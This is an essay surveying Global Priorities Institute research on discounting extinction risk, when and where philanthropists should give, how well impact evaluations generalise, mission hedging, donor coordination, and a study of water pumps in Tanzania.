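The Ramsey rule is unsuitable for valuing protection against extinction, whatever the right value of δ, because it applies only to small changes in the consumption of people who will exist. Officials may have to use mainstream methods anyway. At the Global Priorities Institute's July 2019 workshop, Michael Wulfsohn looked for a method that would satisfy officials and still make sense.

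For example, when η is 1.5, the usual utility function is −2/√c, where c is consumption, and utility falls without limit as c approaches zero. If extinction means zero consumption, then extinction is infinitely bad, so any reduction in its probability, however small, would justify almost any sacrifice.

Wulfsohn addressed this by adding a probability of extinction that depends on what society does. Policymakers can then ask how much consumption to give up for a slightly better chance of survival. The model connects the best level of protection with its marginal cost, time preference, population growth and the value of a statistical life. That value is what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death, scaled up to one whole death. In a hypothetical example, if each of 8 billion people would pay £200 to lower that risk by 0.1 percentage points, the value of a statistical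 life is £200,000, and cutting the risk of immediate extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth £1.6 trillion to people alive today. How much to add for later generations depends on δ and on how many people there will be.

In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the minister Andrew Leigh argued that governments should not abandon cost-benefit analysis when assessing extinction, because they would lose a disciplined way to judge how large the loss would be.

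According to the Global Priorities Institute's transcript, Fleurbaey took a similar position in the Atkinson Lecture but worried more about poverty than extinction. Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem" had led some economists to doubt that cost-benefit analysis works for catastrophes. If a catastrophe can be arbitrarily bad, even a small chance of one may justify an arbitrarily large effort now, and the recommended effort depends heavily on guesses about the worst cases. Fleurbaey doubted that anything in a human life has infinite value. Death shortens a life of finite value, so the loss is also finite. Fleurbaey was less sure about extreme suffering, but noted that people who have suffered badly often seem to find compensation later. A small change to the utility function keeps the losses finite, although they can still be very large.

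Fleurbaey also argued that the world is already catastrophic for the roughly 600 million people in deep poverty. Extinction, like poverty, would affect only some of the people in history, because it would not erase past generations. Greaves, who was chairing, objected that one might affect vastly more people than the other. Fleurbaey agreed that the numbers matter, which grants most of what the case for longtermism requires.

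The argument about poverty is more persuasive when applied to discounting. The high rate given by the Ramsey rule depends on the assumption that future people will be rich. If consumption instead falls by 1% a year, r in the example is 1% − 1.5% = −0.5%, and £1m in 100 years counts as about £1.65m today. If there is a 90% chance of 2% growth and a 10% chance of this decline, the expected present value of the £1m is about £181,000. This is about ten times the original figure, and about nine tenths of it comes from the 10% chance of decline.

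The same applies to inequality within a generation. Fleurbaey's group at Princeton kept Nordhaus's discounting but divided each of the model's twelve regions into richer and poorer people. When climate damage fell mainly on the poor, the best policy became about as urgent as Stern's.

Fleurbaey's main proposal, from work with Stéphane Zuber, was to separate aversion to risk from aversion to inequality. The standard approach uses η to measure both, though there is no obvious reason why the two should be equal. Fleurbaey and Zuber would first replace each possible history with the single level of consumption that would be just as good if everybody had it. For example, if one person has £10,000, another has £40,000, and aversion to inequality is 1.5, that level is about £17,800. Fleurbaey and Zuber would then apply a separate aversion to risk across the possible histories.

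This affects how catastrophic risks should be evaluated. If aversion to risk is stronger than aversion to inequality, society should accept some people doing badly for certain to avoid a chance that everybody does. If aversion to inequality is stronger, it is better for everyone to share the same fate. A practical drawback is that the evaluation depends on all of human history, including people who lived tens of thousands of years ago, but Fleurbaey thought this was manageable.

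### The case for waiting

A donor deciding when to give can compare the return on investments with the rate at which money loses its power to do good. Greaves and colleagues pointed out that private investors are impatient, so market interest rates should exceed the rate at which extra consumption loses value. In the example, markets pay 4% a year and extra consumption loses value at 3% a year, so a donor without pure time preference gains 1% a year by waiting. Over a century, £1m grows to about £54.6m. Each pound then does about 5% as much good as a pound today, so the fund achieves as much as about £2.7m would now.

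However, recipients who know that the money is coming may undo the plan, a problem Trammell described in "Subsidizing Patience", a talk at the July 2019 workshop. A philanthropist might invest a fund for a community's future consumption. If the community is impatient, expects the money and can borrow freely, it will save less or borrow more, and consume much of the gift early. Trammell concluded that the philanthropist does better to subsidise the community's own investment.

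The worked example shows why this could succeed. People with δ at 1% who earn 4% on their savings will choose consumption growth of (4% − 1%) ÷ 1.5, or 2% a year. If a subsidy raises their return to 5%, they will choose growth of about 2.7%, as perfectly patient people would at 4%. Trammell also assumed that returns do not fall as the economy accumulates capital, and worked out the best schedule for paying the subsidies.

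In later papers, Trammell turned from recipients to other funders. Most causes that interest philanthropists have several funders, and *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) considered how a patient donor's spending affects when the others spend. In an invented example, a government has £12m and a foundation has £8m to spend on a health programme over two periods, with no interest. The foundation wants total spending to be equal in the two periods, while the government wants it to be twice as high in the first as in the second. If the foundation waits until the second period, the government spends all its money in the first, and the totals are £12m and £8m.

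Now suppose the foundation gives £4m in the first period. The government can hold back £2.7m for later, which brings the totals to £13.3m and £6.7m, the split it wanted. Two thirds of the foundation's early gift has then only replaced government money. The foundation does better to keep all its money for the second period.

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) found the same pattern in a more general model. In the simplest cases, only impatient funders spend early on, and only patient funders spend later. Impatient funders also benefit from moving first, because they can spend knowing that others will pay later. Earlier models had assumed that all funders discount at the same rate, and Trammell showed that even small differences in their rates change the results substantially.

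The advice to wait is strongest where a patient donor and impatient ones support the same thing. If nobody else would fund a project, the donor has no government money to displace and has to rely on the 1% a year. The argument also doesn't justify waiting forever, because once a fund is large compared with the problem, further growth adds less and less. The idea has had some practical influence, and *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* mentions a Patient Philanthropy Fund at Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving.

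### Reasons to give early

A 1% yearly chance of losing the fund would cancel the 2.7-fold gain from waiting a century, because the fund would have only a 37% chance of lasting that long. A fund can fail through bad investments, confiscation or war. It can also survive but pass to trustees with other aims, and Trammell (2020), in *Philanthropy timing and the hinge of history*, also considered changes in a donor's own values. In its introduction to the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, 80,000 Hours added that humanity might destroy itself before the fund spends anything, or that future people might be so rich that they hardly need it.

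Good opportunities to give may also earn more than the market. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of *When should an effective altruist donate?* (MacAskill 2019), MacAskill thought one of the most important considerations was whether there were particularly good opportunities to build the movement itself. If £1 spent on finding new donors raised £3 within ten years, the return would be about 11% a year, far above 4%. Such returns are a reason to spend while they last, but they cannot continue indefinitely, because a movement eventually runs out of people to persuade.

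*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025), a forum post by Yarrow Bouchard, makes a simpler objection. If a donor gave $10bn to poor people today and they invested it at 7%, they would have $8.68 trillion in 100 years, the same as a foundation that invested it at that rate. If they preferred to spend it sooner, perhaps the donor should respect that. This is a serious objection to delaying gifts to people alive now, but it is weaker when the delay would benefit people not yet born, who have no say in what today's recipients decide.

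Money for preventing extinction is useless once the disaster has happened, but people who wait may know better what to do. At the July workshop, Lewis Ho presented a model of this choice for AI, in which progress arrives in discrete steps and a policymaker decides when to start safety research. Ho also asked how valuable more precise predictions of that progress would be.

The most ambitious argument for giving now is that the present is unusually decisive. "We live during the hinge of history," Parfit wrote, meaning that humanity will survive its most dangerous period if it acts wisely in the next few centuries. At the Global Priorities Institute's December 2019 workshop, MacAskill argued that this claim is extremely unlikely before one looks at the evidence, and that the evidence is too weak to make up for that. For example, if humanity lasts for 10,000 more centuries and each is equally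 likely to be the most important, the chance that ours is the most important is 1 in 10,000. To raise that chance to one half, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false.

Treating all centuries alike is questionable, though. If dangerous technologies come before the means of controlling them, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of growth, the most dangerous centuries will come early. A donor also does not need to know whether this century is the most important of all, only how today's opportunities compare with those the fund might reach, since no fund is likely to last for thousands of centuries. In the example, giving now is better than waiting 100 years if today's opportunities are more than 2.7 times as good as those in 100 years, after allowing for the growth of incomes. If the fund has a 1% chance of being lost each year,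 today's opportunities need only be slightly better.

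## Comparing causes and coordinating donors

Where a donor gives may matter much more than when. In an invented example, nine charities do 1 unit of good per pound and a tenth does 50. A donor who finds the best one achieves more than eight times as much as a donor who picks at random. If the tenth charity did only 2 units, finding it would less than double the donor's impact, and persuading a friend to give the same amount would do more good.

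Greaves and colleagues thought real charities might be closer to the first case. Estimates of cost-effectiveness sometimes differ by several orders of magnitude, even within one cause. But there was little rigorous research on these distributions, and some of the spread could come from errors in the estimates. For example, a charity might top a list only because its one trial happened to go well.

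### From one evaluation to the next

Donors usually rely on studies of what a programme did somewhere else. The economist Eva Vivalt started an organisation to collect such studies, and used them to test how well the results of one predict the results of another. Vivalt (2015) had already pointed out in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Impact Evaluation* that even a similar programme in a similar environment can have different results.

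The collection covered 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme in developing countries, such as deworming, school meals and microfinance. Collins's *Generalisability* gives the main figures from Vivalt's 2020 article. A prediction based on a similar study gets the direction of the effect right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the size of the effect is likely to be wrong by about 249%.

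In a blog post, Vivalt argued for measuring generalisability by τ², the variance of a programme's true effects across settings. If these effects are normally distributed with mean μ, the chance that the programme helps in a new setting is Φ(μ/τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If μ is 1 and τ is 0.5, the chance is about 98%. If μ is still 1 but τ is 2, it falls to about 69%.

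Larger trials would not help much, because Vivalt attributed only 9% of the variation to sampling error in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2019), the slides for a talk in Oxford. The slides' headline figures, 67% for direction and 215% for size, are somewhat more favourable than those in the published article. Vivalt could predict the direction at least 90% of the time for the effect of bed nets on malaria, of conditional cash transfers on school enrolment and of text-message reminders on attendance, but only slightly more than 50% of the time for most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training.

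A single characteristic of the studies explained about two thirds of the variance in deworming's effect on weight, but very little of the variance in conditional cash transfers' effect on attendance. *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, published as Vivalt (2020), also found that programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size. A donor who funds a successful pilot in the hope that a government will adopt it may therefore find that the government's version has a smaller effect.

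Published results may also be too optimistic. Collins describes how DellaVigna and Linos compared two sets of trials of "nudges", small changes in how organisations present choices to people. In trials published in academic journals, nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average. In 126 trials run by two US "Nudge Units", teams that put nudges into practice, the average was 1.4 points. DellaVigna and Linos attributed about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results, which distorted the published average more because trials were small.

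Averages can also hide differences between households, since a loan may help one and ruin another. Greaves and colleagues cited Rachael Meager's work on microcredit, which combined evidence on the distribution of its effects as well as the average. They wanted to know how often well-meant programmes do harm, and whether cost-effectiveness varies more within causes or between them.

Vivalt's results matter most for choices within a cause. If one charity looks 50% better than another on the evidence of a single trial each, a donor can conclude very little from the difference. A hundredfold difference between two causes could still be large after accounting for errors of this size. But the largest claimed differences, such as those between global health and existential risk, come from models of the future rather than from trials, and the errors in those models are much harder to measure.

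### Effects that nobody has observed yet

Even a good trial usually ends long before the most important effects appear. At the Global Priorities Institute's July 2019 workshop, David Bernard discussed a policymaker who wants to know how giving families cash during a child's early years affects the child's income as an adult. A new trial would take at least 20 years to answer that question.

Bernard's alternative was to measure an intermediate outcome, or "surrogate", such as test scores at age 11. Suppose the cash raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations, and in older data, people who scored one standard deviation higher later earned £3,000 a year more. Multiplying the two gives an estimated earnings gain of £600 a year.

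For this to be right, the cash must affect income only through test scores. If the cash also improves children's health, and better health adds £200 a year without changing their scores, the true gain is £800. The link between scores and income must also hold for the children in the trial. If higher scores themselves add only £2,000 of the £3,000, and the rest arises because children with high scores tend to have rich parents, the method overstates the gain from scores by half. Medical researchers often use surrogates, but Bernard said that these strong assumptions had kept the method out of social science.

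Susan Athey and co-authors had extended the theory to many surrogates at once. An estimate can then include health and school attendance as well as test scores, so it misses fewer of the ways the programme affects income. Bernard planned to test this version against trials in development economics that had followed people long enough to measure the final outcome. This is a fair test for effects over decades, but it provides much weaker evidence about effects over centuries, because there are no completed trials of that length to compare with.

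On the second day of the Global Priorities Institute's December 2019 workshop, Benjamin Tereick explained why methods for short-term forecasting do not transfer easily to the far future. Researchers score forecasters after the event has happened, and use the scores to judge them, reward them and help them improve. If the event is a century away, nobody can do any of this in time. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij proposed prediction markets that settle without waiting for the event, and cited experiments in which they worked about as well as ordinary markets, but conceded that there was little evidence either way for horizons well beyond a decade.

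Steven Popper suggested relying less on prediction and looking for present actions that fit long-term objectives across many plausible futures. Daniel Heyen had made a related argument the day before, using a model in which decision-makers adjust to a changing environment. If they can revise their plans, a series of good short-run forecasts can partly replace a good long-run one. A city that can raise its sea wall every ten years mostly needs to know how high the water will be over the next ten. Heyen found that short-run predictability can matter much more than long-run predictability, even when adjustment is expensive, the distant future is very uncertain and decision-makers care a lot about it.

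This is encouraging for policies that people can correct as they go. It helps less with irreversible outcomes, such as extinction or the spread of a technology that nobody can withdraw. A donor who wants to prevent such disasters still needs some idea of which ones are likely, and when.

### Spreading money across causes

A donor who maximises expected value has no reason to divide money between several causes merely because the estimates are uncertain. Greaves and colleagues listed three possible justifications for doing so: returns fall as a cause receives more money, funding something new produces information, and donors may be unsure which moral view is right.

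Falling returns matter mainly to large donors. In an invented example, once cause A has received £a million, the next pound given to it does 10/(1 + a) units of good. Once cause B has received £b million, the next pound does 5/(1 + b) units. Neither has received any money yet. Someone with £1,000 should give it all to A. So should a foundation with £1m, because a pound does more good in A than in B until A has received £1m. A foundation with £10m should give £7m to A and £3m to B. Another pound would then do 1.25 units of good in either cause, so a later small donor could choose either.

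A large funder also has reason to spread its donations because it can use what it learns from a small grant in an unfamiliar area to decide where to give millions later. This reason is weaker for an individual with £1,000, who has less money left to redirect.

Moral uncertainty is a weaker reason to split a budget between causes than it may seem. Suppose a foundation gives 60% credence to a view that favours helping animals and 40% to one that favours helping people. If it can compare the stakes on the two views, it can calculate the expected value of each option and fund the better one until its returns fall below the other's. Splitting the budget 60–40 needs a further argument, such as that the two views measure value in ways that nobody can compare.

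### Investing for a cause

A donor who waits to give also has to choose investments, and the asset with the highest expected return may not be the best. Money is worth more to a donor when it can do more good, so it helps to hold assets that pay well at those times. Greaves and colleagues cited a 2017 paper by Brigitte Roth Tran on this strategy, called *mission hedging*.

Suppose that a pound will do either 1 or 3 units of good, with equal probability. A safe asset that pays £1 in both cases yields 2 units on average. An asset that pays £0.50 in the first case and £1.50 in the second also pays £1 on average, but yields (0.50 × 1 + 1.50 × 3) ÷ 2 = 2.5 units. In general, if R is what the asset pays and V is the good that each pound does,

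E[RV] = E[R] × E[V] + Cov(R, V).

The covariance here is 0.5, which accounts for the entire gain. The donor could accept an average payout 20% lower and still do as well as with the safe asset.

The example assumes that a pound does the same amount of good however much the donor spends. If the total good instead rises with the square root of spending, the hedge yields about 2.19 units, a gain of about 10% rather than 25%. Mission hedging is therefore most useful to donors who are small compared with their cause.

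Greaves and colleagues gave the example of an organisation that funds renewable energy and buys shares in oil companies. If fossil fuels become unexpectedly profitable, perhaps because someone discovers large new reserves, the organisation will have more money to spend on renewables. But the strategy depends on the organisation being right about when money does the most good. Cheap oil might also make renewable projects harder to sell, so each pound would achieve less. If the asset in the example paid £1.50 when a pound did 1 unit of good and £0.50 when it did 3, it would yield only 1.5 units, less than the safe asset.

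Donors who have not yet chosen a cause may still be able to hedge. Greaves and colleagues called the link between an asset's value and the ease of doing good its "philanthropic beta", and asked whether it could be estimated with the ordinary market beta, which measures how closely an asset follows the stock market. Suppose slumps and booms are equally likely, and a pound does 3 units of good in a slump and 1 in a boom. A pound invested in a share fund that pays £0.60 in a slump and £1.60 in a boom returns £1.10 on average, but does an average of 1.7 units of good, compared with 2 for a pound held in cash.

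They also suggested a "charitable discount rate swap". A philanthropist would pay if opportunities to do good became expensive faster than expected, for instance because a vaccine arrived early, and would receive money if those opportunities stayed cheap for longer. The other party would probably have to be a philanthropist with a different cause, and it is unclear how many such pairs exist.

When many small donors support one cause, each may be right to ignore risk, because no single donor's losses will affect what the cause can achieve. But if they all hold shares in the same industry, a crash will cut all their budgets at once, and the cause may lose its best projects. They would do better to diversify as a group, which requires some coordination.

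### Why donors wait for each other

Coordination is harder when donors want different things. Suppose that two donors have £1m each. Both value a shared charity, which has room for only £1m, at 10. Each values their own second choice at 8 and the other's second choice at 2. If each donor makes a single gift, the results are:

| | Second donor funds the shared charity | Second donor funds their own second choice |
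|---|---|---|
| **First donor funds the shared charity** | 10 for each | 12 for the first, 18 for the second |
| **First donor funds their own second choice** | 18 for the first, 12 for the second | 10 for each |

Both donors would like somebody to fund the shared charity, since 12 is better than 10, but each would much rather the other did it, since 18 is better than 12. A donor who expects the other to give in eventually will wait, and if both wait, the shared charity gets nothing.

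The loss can be large. If neither donor knows what the other will do, in one equilibrium each funds the shared charity with a probability of 20%. The charity then goes unfunded 64% of the time, and each donor's expected payoff is only 11.6.

Suppose instead that they agree to give £500,000 each to the shared charity and the rest to their own second choices. Each then gets 10 + 4 + 1 = 15. The agreement settles who pays, but the combined total is 30, the same as when one donor funds the shared charity alone.

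The agreement is also fairly easy to keep if both donors pay at the same time. A donor who secretly gives everything to their second choice gets 14 instead of 15, because the shared charity then loses half its budget. But a donor who can hold back until the other notices the gap and fills it gets 18. The donors therefore need a way to commit, such as an account that releases the money only when both have contributed.

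Private information makes coordination harder, because a donor can get a better deal by pretending to care little about the shared charity, so that the other donor feels obliged to pay. Greaves and colleagues hoped that mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies rules that give people reason to be honest, would help. They noted a known obstacle, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that two parties who each know only their own valuation cannot always trade efficiently. They asked whether the theorem also applies to "moral trade", in which people with different values each do something for the other's cause.

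In 2018, the Global Priorities Institute's working group on donor coordination considered how to reduce spending on contests that only one side can win, such as political campaigns. If two donors plan to give £1m each to opposing candidates, and the gifts would cancel out, both would do better to give the money to a charity they both like.

More altruism does not necessarily solve these problems. Selfish people who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate because each threatens to stop if the other cheats. A donor who cares about a charity's beneficiaries may be unable to make that threat believable, because carrying it out would hurt those beneficiaries. Greaves and colleagues wanted economists to find out when this happens, and whether there is an optimal level of altruism. Motives also matter, because two donors who give partly for the satisfaction of giving may both insist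 on funding the shared charity, which wastes £1m.

### Water pumps in Tanzania

O'Keeffe-O'Donovan, one of GPI's first two economists, studied a real case of uncoordinated giving. More than 500 organisations had installed hand-powered water pumps in rural Tanzania, and many did not work. The research predates GPI and formed the first chapter of O'Keeffe-O'Donovan's doctoral dissertation, *Social Interactions In Empirical Microeconomics* (2017).

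In an early account, *Water, Spillovers and Free Riding*, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan (2016) analysed 10,747 hand pumps, of which 63% worked. A pump was more likely to work if there were others of the same technology nearby, and less likely if there were pumps of a different technology. The first pattern suggests that similar pumps are easier to maintain together, because local mechanics know them and spare parts are available. The second may be due to free riding, since a community has less reason to repair its pump if people can walk to a neighbour's.

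A nearby pump of the same kind can have both effects at once, and the raw data show only the net result. O'Keeffe-O'Donovan therefore modelled maintenance as a game on a network, in which each community's decision depends on its neighbours' decisions and on how far away and how similar their water sources are. The model can predict what would happen under different arrangements.

According to the abstract the Global Priorities Institute published in November 2018, using one standard technology would raise the share of working pumps by 6 percentage points. Charging fees for water everywhere would raise it by 11 points, because people have less reason to rely on a neighbour's pump if they must pay to use it. If these figures applied to all 10,747 pumps, about 640 and 1,180 more pumps would work, respectively. The extra water would modestly improve child survival and school attendance.

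These estimates depend on the assumption that the similarity of neighbouring water sources is unrelated to anything else that affects whether pumps work. But an organisation that installs many identical pumps in one district may also train mechanics there, or it may choose districts where the groundwater is easy to reach. The estimated benefit of standardisation would then include benefits that come from training or geology.

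O'Keeffe-O'Donovan warned in 2016 against treating the early results as a policy prescription, since different pumps may suit different terrain. At that stage, the estimated gain from standardisation was 7 percentage points, from 67% to 74%, in a subset of 4,116 pumps. Communities might also leave old pumps broken because they expect someone to install a new one, and accounting for this would require a model of decisions over time. More working pumps would not necessarily increase welfare, since fees might keep pumps running while driving the poorest households to dirtier water.

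The study is better evidence of the costs of fragmented provision than of how to end it. It models the communities that maintain the pumps, but takes as given the choices of the organisations that installed them. Those organisations may have disagreed about technology, like the two donors who disagree about their second choices, or they may not have known what the others were doing. A shared register of pumps might solve the lack of information, but not the disagreement.

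O'Keeffe-O'Donovan posted a longer version as *Water, Spillovers, and Free Riding* (2020) and later submitted the paper to a journal. The current abstract still reports that fees reduce free riding and that standard technology makes maintenance cheaper, but it no longer gives the 6- and 11-point estimates. It adds that school attendance improves more for girls, who collect most of the water.
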